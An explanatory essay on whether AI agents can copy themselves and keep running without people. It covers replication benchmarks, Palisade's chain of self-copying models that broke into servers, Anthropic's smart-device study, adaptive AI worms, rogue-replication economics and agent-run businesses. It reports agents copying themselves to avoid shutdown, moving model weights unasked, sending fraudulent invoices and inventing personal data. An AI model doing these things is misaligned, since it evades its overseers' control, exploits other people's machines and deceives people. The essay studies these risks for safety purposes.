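| Von Neumann's part | Equivalent in an AI agent |
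|---|---|
| Description | The files in the folder, including the weights |
| Copier | The computer's ordinary commands for copying files |
| Constructor | The computer and software that turn the files into a running program |
| Controller | The running agent, which decides what to copy, install and start |

The match is imperfect because von Neumann's constructor builds a whole new machine, whereas the AI agent needs a computer that somebody else built, much as a virus needs a cell's machinery. An agent can also cope with an incomplete description. The Fudan researchers deliberately left some necessary software off the list, and the agents had to notice what was missing and install it.

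Under von Neumann's scheme, installing just any AI model doesn't count as self-replication, because the copy must also be able to replicate. Before the Fudan studies, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested whether their models could install Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. Pan and colleagues object that such a model couldn't go on to replicate itself.

### The first tests

To copy itself, an agent has to get its weights, get a computer that can run them, set up the software and check that the copy works. Each step is much harder for some models than for others. Getting the weights is trivial for an open-weight model, but a closed model would have to get them out of its developer's guarded servers. Renting a suitable computer costs money, and the rental company may ask for proof of identity.

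*Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), the first Fudan study, tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. The researchers gave each model control of a command line and told it to "replicate yourself as a running instance on the local device". Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five, and neither ever refused. With so few trials, the difference could be due to chance.

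Some failures show that a model may understand little about its own components. In three trials, Llama didn't work out how to replicate. It sometimes missed that the copy needed its own language model, and sometimes started a dummy program in place of one. In another failed trial, an agent suspected that two programs were competing for the same network port and shut down the server running its own model.

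The second study, published in March 2025, tested 32 models ten times each. This time the copy had to run in a separate virtual computer, which the agent could start with a password that the researchers supplied. A trial counted as a success if the copy was running and answered a greeting. Eleven models succeeded at least once, and the best did so in seven of ten trials. One of the eleven, Qwen2.5 14B, was small enough to run on a personal computer. The paper gives this model's success rate as 10 per cent in one place and 30 per cent in another.

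A model that succeeds 20 per cent of the time has about a one-in-nine chance of failing all ten trials, so some of the other 21 models may also have been able to replicate. Models with higher scores on a general test of ability tended to do better, which suggests that the skill comes with general competence and doesn't need special training.

These results seemed to contradict those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested stronger models and found that they could do only a few of the tasks replication requires. Pan and colleagues think the companies failed to bring out what their models could do. The Fudan team's software made each model explain the situation, identify what was missing and plan three steps ahead before acting.

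But the tasks were different too. The companies' tests included obtaining resources, for example by setting up a Bitcoin wallet or starting a machine on a commercial cloud platform. The Fudan agents began in a folder containing their own weights and code, had the password for the second computer, and had been told to replicate. The researchers had largely completed the first two stages for them, so the tests mainly measured whether the agents could set up the software and get the copy running. Starting with the weights is realistic for an open-weight model, but for a closed model it would leave out what is probably the hardest part.

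### RepliBench and the newest scores

*RepliBench*, a 2025 benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests the stages of self-replication separately. Its 20 evaluations, each made up of several tasks, cover four areas: getting the weights, getting money or computing power, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running while avoiding a return to human control. In one task, an agent must open an account with a cloud provider, using simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it must get a model's weights past security measures of varying strength. The agents work in a sealed environment with imitations of most outside services.

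The institute tested seven models. The best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 evaluations, and on nine when it faced only the hardest versions. The scoring was generous, since a model passed a task if any of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in 7 per cent of attempts would pass about half the time.

Every model failed the identity check, which required a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity card. Many drew the card from simple shapes. Some low scores may reflect unwillingness more than inability, because models sometimes skipped steps that seemed unethical or refused to continue once they noticed the environment was simulated.

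The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) covers 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at installing copies of themselves and keeping those copies running.

High scores on separate tasks don't guarantee success at the whole job. An agent with a 60 per cent chance of passing each of four stages, and no retries, would complete all four only 13 per cent of the time. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean a model could replicate, or that it would try to without being asked.

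Air and colleagues tested the whole sequence in May 2026. Their agents had to break into a second computer, which the researchers had made easy to attack, and then install a working model on it. The table gives the results for some of the models. The last column counts refusals as failures.

| Model | Model it installed | Success when it didn't refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5 122B | 6% | 6% |
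| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5 122B | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5 122B | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5 122B | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | Itself | 33% | 27% |

The third column measures capability better than the last, which also depends on whether the model complies. GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs. Refusals offer limited protection in an open-weight model, because people who download it can cheaply train it to stop refusing.

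For several models, copying was harder than breaking in. When it didn't refuse, Qwen3.5 122B gained full control of the second computer in 64 per cent of runs, but the helper agent it had started found the model files in only 26 per cent. This suggests that starting in the right folder helped the Fudan agents considerably.

Anthropic published a newer set of tests in October 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole self-replication process in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic thinks small models may be only months away from copying themselves onto ordinary internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens.

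### Do models copy themselves unasked?

All of these scores come from models instructed to replicate or to carry out parts of the process. To measure what models do without such instructions, *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) gave 21 models a task that didn't mention copying but where copying could help. Each agent ran as an online service on a cluster of computers, where it could start more instances of itself with a single command.

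In one scenario, too many requests were arriving, and the agent had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting instances down to save resources, and the agent had to keep its service available. The researchers ran ten trials of each scenario per model and recorded how often the agent made more copies than the job required.

| Model | Too many copies under heavy load | Too many copies when instances were being shut down |
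|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ 32B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Under heavy load, Qwen2.5 72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both restored the service every time, but Claude made an average of two copies per trial and Qwen made nearly seven. When instances were being shut down, Claude made more copies than Qwen. A model's tendency to make too many copies therefore seems to depend heavily on the task.

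Zhang and colleagues conclude that a threat to an agent's survival can lead it to copy itself aggressively. Their results give only mixed support for this. Qwen2.5 72B and QwQ 32B made too many copies in every trial under heavy load, but never did so when instances were being shut down. The agents in the shutdown scenario had also been told to keep the service continuously available, and a cautious human engineer might start some spare instances too.

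In a further test, the researchers returned to the heavy-load scenario and forbade the agents to use any of the cluster's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and o4-mini's copying rate fell from 90 to 20 per cent. The researchers then told the agents more directly that they would be shut down and replaced if they failed. This raised o4-mini's rate to 30 per cent, a difference of one trial in ten, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet still made no copies.

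Much of this also falls short of full self-replication. The cluster's own software handled most of the process of starting each instance. The closed models' weights stayed on their developers' servers, so their "copies" were new instances of a program that sent requests to the same model.

In the second Fudan study, an agent copied its weights as well. The researchers asked an agent running on Qwen2.5 72B to read a file about a system upgrade, and to try to keep the system operating and preserve its ongoing processes. According to the file, the old version would be shut down permanently. The agent reasoned that this would interrupt the ongoing processes, so it set up a complete working copy of itself on another server. Nobody had told it to replicate, but it had been told to keep the system running, and the copy served that task. We can't tell from this single case how often this would happen.

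In other tests, models have moved weights without being told to, as when o1 tried to copy itself to avoid being replaced. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models moved another model's weights. But moving weights to a safe place is only part of replication, because the copy doesn't run until someone installs it.

When the AI Security Institute introduced RepliBench, it suggested that a lack of ability, rather than of motivation, might be the main thing keeping models from escaping human control. By December 2025, its findings, which covered models released up to that October, showed a steep rise in replication scores but no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. A lack of ability wouldn't explain why no attempts were seen.

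## How far could copies spread?

A population of AI copies grows if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. Epidemiologists apply the same rule to diseases and call this average the reproduction number, R. If an outbreak starts with N copies, the nth generation after them contains roughly

N × Rⁿ

copies. The table follows two outbreaks that each start with 100.

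| Generation | R = 1.5 | R = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 150 | 80 |
| 2 | 225 | 64 |
| 5 | 759 | 33 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 11 |
| 20 | 332,526 | 1 |

The second outbreak dies out after about 500 copies in total, counting the original 100.

If a copy takes T hours to make each new copy and survives for L hours on average, then R, the average number of new copies it makes, is L/T. Defenders can therefore stop an outbreak without finding every copy, as long as they remove copies faster than the copies replace themselves.

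Growth also slows as targets run out. If a fraction f of the suitable machines already has a copy or a security fix, R falls to R × (1 − f). An outbreak with an R of 5 stops growing when f reaches 80 per cent, because 5 × 0.2 = 1.

### Worms, with and without intelligence

A program can spread widely without being intelligent. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program, or worm, that reached a roughly estimated 6,000 of the 60,000 computers then on the internet. It used a fixed set of methods and had no understanding of the network. Before installing itself, the worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but one time in seven it installed itself regardless of the result. Copies accumulated until the machines became so slow that their operators noticed.

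Later worms spread faster but were no more intelligent. Slammer, which appeared in 2003, was only 376 bytes long, and the number of machines it infected doubled about every 8.5 seconds at first. More recently, a botnet (a network of hijacked machines that an attacker controls) called Kimwolf took over more than two million devices, mostly cheap Android television boxes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*).

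Intelligence could help a worm break into machines its author didn't foresee. An ordinary worm stops spreading once a security fix closes the openings it was written to use. In the formula, the fix raises f, and a worm that can find another way in lowers it again.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a worm of this kind, which used an open-weight language model to plan a separate attack on each machine. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the results of 15 week-long trials on an isolated network of 33 machines. The worm copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines (62 per cent), and its longest line of descent ran to seven generations. It also read public security notices and exploited three weaknesses disclosed after the model was trained. But the researchers had deliberately made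 the network vulnerable, and they didn't try to make the worm hard to notice.

The disadvantage of a worm that carries its own model is its size. One of the models that Palisade Research used in its replication test has about 119 gigabytes of weights, more than 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Few machines can run such a model, so the worm has far fewer targets. Guan and colleagues' design partly avoids this problem, because copies on weak machines can send queries to a model on a stronger machine that the worm has already taken over.

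### Palisade's chain of copies

In Palisade's test of May 2026, models had to break into a second computer and set up a working model there. Only the Qwen models were copying their own weights. Air and colleagues also tested whether those copies could make further copies. In one set of trials, Qwen3.5 122B had to get through three targets in turn, each with a different weakness. Excluding refusals, it succeeded in 19 per cent of attempts on the first target, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. The decline doesn't show that copies get worse, since their weights are identical and the targets differed. Refusals also varied, from none on the second target to 78 per cent of runs on the third.

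A 6 per cent success rate may still be enough for the number of copies to grow. A copy would need about 17 attempts, on average, to produce one new copy. A successful replication took roughly an hour, so 17 attempts at that pace would take less than a day. It would be harder to find 17 suitable targets and to fail 16 times without defenders noticing.

In a separate demonstration, Palisade rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave Qwen3.6 27B one prompt on the first machine and then left it alone. It broke into the second machine, copied over its weights, its software and the prompt, and started the copy, which then attacked the third. After 2 hours and 41 minutes, the model had reached all four machines and the researchers ended the experiment. This was self-replication in von Neumann's sense too, because the copies could make further copies.

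Each step took about 54 minutes. If every copy had kept making another at that pace, there would have been more than 100 million after a day. Such a simple extrapolation is unreliable because there aren't 100 million badly protected servers with the right chips. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes a public simulator in which Palisade projects how agents would spread if they were as effective in the real world. How far they could spread depends mainly on the number of easy targets, which the experiment didn't measure. Palisade had told the agents where to find each target, and each target had one simple weakness and no other defences. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck would probably be finding servers that are both powerful and poorly protected.

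### Anthropic's cheap devices

Anthropic's October 2026 study considered far more common targets, such as television boxes and smart ovens. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated whether small models could set themselves up on this kind of hardware and spread across it. They ran three main experiments, and Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) lists the models used in each.

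| Test | Who did the setting up | Model they set up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine types of hardware | Qwen3.5 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Worked on 8 of 9 types |
| Eight simulated Android devices | GLM-5.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | Reached all 8 in 4 of 5 trials |
| 15 real television boxes | The researchers | Gemma 4 26B | Ran at 0.39 tokens a second |

None of the three involved a model copying itself. In the second, GLM-5.2 spread a much smaller model made by another company. Sivesind (2026) reports in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, its weights would take up 372 gigabytes, the combined memory of 93 of the television boxes. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the simulated devices were too small for it, according to the Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

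Switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the spread in Zhou and Freeman's experiment, so their replicator had a central shut-off point, although they warn that such a replicator would have none. To remove that weakness, a model small enough to run on the devices would have to direct the copying itself. The smaller models in the study could do many of the steps but couldn't reliably combine them.

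Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that when models left notes for later copies, success at setting up a device rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent in later ones. A spreading population might therefore become more capable without any change to its weights. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no measurable difference.

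### Two million television boxes

The 15 boxes cost about $55 each, and each had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to hold the 26-billion-parameter model alone. Split across all 15, the model produced 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a piece of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes.

Suppose a botnet the size of Kimwolf ran the same model on two million boxes. They would form about 133,000 groups of 15, and together these would produce

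133,333 × 0.39 = 52,000 tokens a second

Stanciuc reports that a network of this size would have about as much computing power as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. The two figures agree if one H100 produces 1,300 tokens a second with this model, which is plausible for a chip handling many requests at once. The real total would probably be lower, because Anthropic's boxes shared a local network, whereas boxes in different homes would exchange data over slower connections. The groups also couldn't solve a problem faster by working together if each step depended on the one before.

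Forty H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour to rent at the prices Air and colleagues give, so anyone with a few thousand dollars a day could get the same computing power without hijacking anything. The main advantage of the hijacked machines is that nobody can switch them all off at once.

A single computer can hold only a much weaker model. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, put a one-billion-parameter model on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it a list of three devices to control. The model soon issued a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

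Spreading would be slow as well. Red Code reports Anthropic's estimate that preparing a device takes 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5 9B and 71 to 150 hours with the 26-billion-parameter model. If the number of devices doubled every 28 to 51 hours, growing from one device to two million would take 21 doublings, or between three and a half and six and a half weeks. This assumes that nobody removes any copies and that there is always another device to infect.

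Stanciuc notes that internet providers could detect a spreading model by the large files it would send between devices that don't normally communicate, and could then quarantine the affected customers. If they did so within 24 hours on average, R would be at most 24/28, or 0.86, and the outbreak would die out. If infected boxes stayed online for ten days, R would be between 4.7 and 8.6. Few people check what their television box is doing, so the outcome would depend largely on the providers.

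### Will small models replicate by the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman predict that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. Red Code describes this as the level needed for reliable self-replication on such devices, but Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators "may be possible soon after", and they call the date a rough estimate.

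Five months before Anthropic's forecast, a small model, Qwen3.6 27B, had in one sense already met it by copying itself between servers in Palisade's test. But those servers had powerful chips, and the forecast concerns cheap and unfamiliar devices.

Palisade's results also give a rough idea of how far small models lagged behind GLM-5.2. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, rates GLM-5.2's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. In Palisade's test, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs it didn't refuse, compared with 33 per cent for Qwen3.6 27B. A gap of that size can close quickly, since Claude Opus 4.5, released three months before Opus 4.6, had managed 16 per cent. Small models improved less. Qwen3.5 35B never completed the task in 25 runs, and its successor of the same size did so in 4 of 31.

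The forecast therefore looks plausible, though it is hard to settle with so few trials. GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five attempts, but a model that succeeds only half the time would do at least that well in about one in five sets of five attempts. A small model that matched GLM-5.2 would still have to run at the speed of the hardware it had infected. At 0.39 tokens a second, the 71 to 150 hours in Anthropic's estimate allow only 100,000 to 210,000 tokens, which an agent can easily use up on one difficult installation.

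### The experts' doubts

Security experts have criticised both studies for using easy targets. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and expected Palisade's agents to look far less frightening on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux project, objected that Anthropic's software launched the agents, that the researchers told them to spread, and that the target devices required no login. He thought the experiment was designed to succeed and still didn't show self-replication.

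Kurtzer is right about the last point, since GLM-5.2 never copied itself. His complaint that the agents were following instructions matters less, because both studies measured what models can do when told to. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that the missing login makes their success rate an upper bound. But that setup is less artificial than it sounds, since manufacturers have often sold such devices with weak security, and Kimwolf infected two million devices without needing AI to break in. Air and colleagues concede that their targets lacked normal defences, but reply that their main contribution concerns what happens after a break-in, and that other research shows AI getting better at breaking in.

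Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* also point out that moving hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would look suspicious. Air and colleagues answer that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that their agents used several methods to move the files. They add that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. Their reply is fairly strong for the servers in Palisade's study, because a machine powerful enough to run the model is likely to be in a place where people often move models, but it doesn't apply to a model spreading between televisions.

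The experts also doubt that the hardware exists. One of them told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too many resources to feasibly replicate itself at present. Air and colleagues accept that few servers on the public internet have suitable chips, but expect this to change as capable models shrink and more companies install such chips. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade, warned that the world is rapidly approaching a point where a rogue AI could copy itself to thousands of computers and nobody could shut it down. The experiments support a narrower claim, since the models that copied themselves were small enough to run on one or two chips. The most capable models, which would be the hardest to outwit, are also more difficult to move because of their size.

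### What has happened outside laboratories

Ordinary worms and botnets have spread across millions of machines, and AI agents have broken into real organisations. In the most serious of the Claude break-ins, a malicious package reached outside systems, but Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026) describes no copying of the model's weights.

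Palisade's four-country chain came closest to real conditions because it ran on commercial cloud machines, but Palisade had rented them all and deliberately made them vulnerable. Zhou and Freeman, quoted by Saxton, say that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". If a model started copying itself between strangers' computers, the first copies might go unnoticed, so the lack of known cases is better evidence against a large outbreak than against a small one.

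### Copies that pay their way

A population of AI agents could also grow by renting computers instead of breaking into them. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests how well AI agents work on their own, published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* in 2024. It considers whether agents outside human control could earn money, obtain more computing power and avoid being shut down.

PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources* summarises METR's view that rogue agents could earn significant sums illegally, for example by competing in existing markets for scams. They could then obtain a substantial number of chips through unofficial channels. If they ran the chips in hidden clusters, the authorities would probably find it impractical to shut them all down.

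The growth formula applies here too, with income in place of break-ins. Qwen3.6 27B runs on a single chip that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. At $1.50, a copy has to earn $36 a day to keep running. If it earns $48 a day, it can save $12 a day and pay for another copy's first day after three days. A copy that lasts ten days would then start about three others, so the population would grow quickly. If each copy earns only $30 a day, it will run out of money, and the population will shrink even if nobody is looking for the copies.

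Each copy would probably earn less as the copies multiplied, because they would compete for the same victims. If all the scams open to them brought in $1 million a day, that could pay for at most about 28,000 copies at $36 each, and further growth would require another source of income. The copies would also compete with human scammers, and banks would presumably respond to a sudden rise in fraud.

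METR also sets a high bar for shutdown, which is finding every hidden cluster. That may well be impractical, but the authorities could shrink the population by finding clusters faster than the agents could pay for new ones. They could also cut the agents' income by freezing accounts or blocking payments. A small number of agents might still survive for years.

METR took the threat of rogue replication seriously but gave lower priority to a separate testing threshold for it. It concentrated instead on more general abilities, such as adapting to new circumstances and working without supervision. An agent would need those abilities to run a business and hide from investigators, so testing for them should also give some warning of rogue replication.

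### Copies in space

Von Neumann probes, the self-copying spaceships in Bostrom's and Arbital's lists, are the long-range version of the same idea. If each probe sends out two others and 60 per cent of them arrive and work, R is 1.2 and the population grows. At 40 per cent, R is 0.8 and the population dies out. Nobody would be at the destination to remove the probes, so R would depend on how reliable they were.

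If no probe failed, 37 doublings would produce more than 100 billion probes, about one for every star in the Milky Way by the lower estimates. But distance would soon limit the growth, because probes in the middle would run out of unvisited stars and only those at the edge could continue. If a probe took 100 years to travel 10 light years, at a tenth of the speed of light, and then 500 years to build its successors, the edge would advance 10 light years every 600 years. It would cross the galaxy's 100,000 light years in 6 million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age. The probes would have to make their own computer chips out of rock and ice, whereas every AI copy so far has run on a machine that people built.

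## Could AI keep itself running without people?

No AI system today could keep itself running for long if people stopped working. Self-sufficiency comes in degrees, though, and an agent that pays its own bills is much easier to imagine than one that makes its own chips.

| Level | What AI would have to do | What it would still depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Paying for computing power | Earn enough to rent servers | Customers, banks, hosting companies and their technicians |
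| Keeping existing machines running | Repair data centres, power stations and robots | The people and factories that supply fuel and spare parts |
| Replacing the supply chain | Mine, refine and manufacture everything, including chips and robots | Raw materials and a source of energy |

### Paying for computing power

An agent supports itself financially if its income covers the cost of goods, advertising and running its model. Several companies have tested this by giving agents small businesses to run.

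In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers' messages, while staff from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, filled the refrigerator. The shop lost money in the first phase. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the model only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model to run such a business.

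In the second phase, newer models could see what each item had cost and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop then had few weeks with a loss, and it opened branches in New York and London. A second agent, appointed by Anthropic as chief executive, probably helped less, since it approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused. People still stocked the shelves and checked every purchase. The shop's results also depended on its customers. Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing for discounts, but when Wall Street Journal reporters became the customers, they talked the model into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

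AI agents have done worse at running shops open to the public. Since April 2026, an agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs. Mona arranged the electricity and internet connection, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. But it also bought 3,000 rubber gloves, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Andon Labs suspected that earlier orders were no longer in the text the model could use. By mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent more than $16,000, including some setup costs.

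The café still wasn't profitable in November. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. On those days, Mona would have made no profit even if the coffee, the rent and the baristas had been free.

An online business avoids rent and wages. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave seven agents a computer and $300 each and told them to make as much money as they could in 72 hours. Apart from $5 that one agent paid itself, they earned nothing. Running the models cost about $2,800, or $133 per agent per day, although nearly all the agents chose to stay idle most of the time. Their earnings wouldn't have covered even the $36 a day it costs to run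 a small open-weight model.

Some agents tried dishonest methods. One running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered. The researchers voided the invoices as soon as complaints arrived, so the lack of revenue is weak evidence of what an agent could earn by fraud if nobody stepped in.

The newest test is Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which three leading models each ran five online businesses. Each business started with $1,000, a bank account and a card, and could not send unsolicited messages (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*). All 15 lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models.

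| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it spent the least, but low spending alone would not pay for a server. Fable's businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they must have spent about $1,711. Only 1.7 per cent of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 per cent for a typical business run by people. At that higher rate, the same advertising would have brought in about $1,640, almost enough to cover the spending. Fable would still have had to cover the cost of the extra orders and of its own computing power. The trial lasted only three days, and many new businesses run by people lose money for much longer.

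In simulations, agents already make money. GPT-6 Astra ranks first on Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, ending a simulated year of running a vending machine with about $15,500 on average. But a simulation includes only the difficulties its designers thought of, and Anthropic's staff and the Journal's reporters came up with many others.

Other developers have made income a condition of staying in operation. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that earns money online, pays its running costs and uses its funds to start further instances. In the paper's example, the agent earns $5 from a task such as designing a poster and spends $0.75, but these figures are illustrative, not measured. The open-source project Automaton implements the condition in code, and its creator, Sigil, says that an agent that cannot pay stops existing. According to the cryptocurrency publication Bankless, the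 program monitors the balance in the agent's digital wallet, and the agent has to earn enough to keep running.

Under a rule like this, the agents still running after a year will be the ones that found some way to pay, whether or not their owners would have approved of it. The agents still depend on people, though. In an update, Sigil mentions buying more servers for the project's cloud service.

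Agents also depend on people to open accounts and accept legal responsibility. In Andon Labs' test, Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business and asked for human help 21 times. Fable would not enter a false date of birth on a form, but Neon twice made one up. Honest agents therefore need a person's help more than dishonest ones do, at least when nobody checks the information. Faisal reports that Andon Labs concluded leading models can't yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. Fable's figures support this, and cheaper computing power would bring models closer to profitability even if they didn't improve.

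### Keeping existing machines running

An AI with money can pay for repairs only while people are willing to do them. Andon Labs' agents hire people to do physical work. Fortune (2026) reports that the café's lead agent advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and offered the job. In the San Francisco shop, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers, though Andon Labs is their legal employer. An AI could hire electricians in the same way, but it would need robots to do the work without people.

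How soon a data centre would fail without repairs depends less on its computers than on the equipment they share. Suppose 5 per cent of its servers break down each year and nobody replaces them. After 13 years, just over half would still work. But suppose the servers also rely on five shared systems, such as the transformer, the cooling plant and the network link, and each has a 10 per cent chance per year of a fault that stops the whole site. The chance that all five get through a year is

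0.9⁵ = 0.59

so the site would have an even chance of stopping within about 16 months, with nearly all its servers intact. Spare transformers and pumps would help, but something would have to connect them. The power station supplying the site has its own pumps and transformers and, if it burns gas, needs fuel every day.

Anthropic has tested how well its models can control a robot that they haven't used before. In *Project Fetch* (2025), eight employees with little experience of robotics split into two teams, one of which could use Claude, and tried to make a four-legged robot fetch a beach ball. The team with Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team completed six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long.

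Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, a step that held up the other team until the organisers gave it a hint. The team using Claude still made an ordinary mistake when it told its robot to move at one metre per second for five seconds with the other team's table less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. The experiment had only two teams and lasted one day, so it can't show precisely how much Claude helped.

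At that time, Claude Opus 4.1 couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck on the connection. Ten months later, in *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated most of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first instruction and approved the model's commands. Claude took under 10 minutes to complete the four tasks that both teams had managed earlier. Those tasks had taken the team with Claude 181 minutes and the team without it 361.

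But the robot still didn't fetch the ball. Claude could steer it behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to fetch it. People with a handheld controller had learned to do so with some practice, by watching where the ball rolled and correcting the next push. A more experienced researcher later wrote a program that fetched the ball without human control, and Ilie and colleagues think that current models could do the same with more time and better tools.

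Replacing a failed cooling pump involves both kinds of work. The robot's controller has to communicate with unfamiliar equipment, which models now do very quickly, and the robot has to loosen a stiff bolt without shearing it, which is more like nudging the ball. Project Fetch used one type of robot, which had no hands, so its results don't show how well a machine designed for repairs would do. Robots have welded car bodies for decades, but each body on a production line arrives in the same place and position, whereas a leak can be anywhere.

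Repair robots would also wear out. They could repair one another until the spare parts ran out, and then they would need a factory to make more.

### Closure and NASA's lunar factory

In engineering, a system's closure is the share of its own parts that it can make. A lathe alone can make few of the parts of another lathe, but a workshop with about a dozen different machine tools can make nearly all the parts of every tool in it, so closure is a property of the whole collection. People still have to direct the cutting and assemble the parts. In their review of self-replicating machines, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle therefore distinguish between closure of materials, energy and control, and a self-sufficient system needs all three.

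Von Neumann left most of this problem aside. In his first design, the self-copying machine sat in a stockroom of ready-made parts and only had to pick out and assemble the ones it needed.

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought together a team at Santa Clara University in California to design a factory that would build more factories from lunar soil rather than from a stock of ready-made parts. Machines would first pave the site by melting the ground with sunlight from large mirrors. Robotic loaders would dig up soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful elements, and a casting robot would pour molten rock and metal into plaster moulds. Electric carts would carry the parts along rails, large mobile robots would assemble them, and a canopy of solar cells would supply the power.

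Two gaps remained: chlorine and electronics. The chemical process needed chlorine to extract aluminium, and lunar soil contains so little that it limited how fast the factory could grow. The team included a chip-making plant but considered it more speculative than the rest, and suggested that sending chips from Earth might be more practical, like vitamins that a body needs in small amounts but can't make.

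A factory can stop for lack of the few parts it doesn't make. For example, a factory might have 400 machines, each with an electronic controller that lasts eight months. Every month it uses 1,000 replacement parts. It makes 950 of them and buys the other 50, which are the controllers, so its closure is 95 per cent. It keeps 150 controllers in its warehouse.

The factory can make 95 per cent of its parts, but it still shuts down if deliveries of the rest stop. Its stock lasts three months. In the fourth month 50 machines stop, and another 50 stop every month after that, until none are running at the end of the eleventh. The factory would probably shut down sooner, because some of the parts it makes have to pass through several machines in turn.

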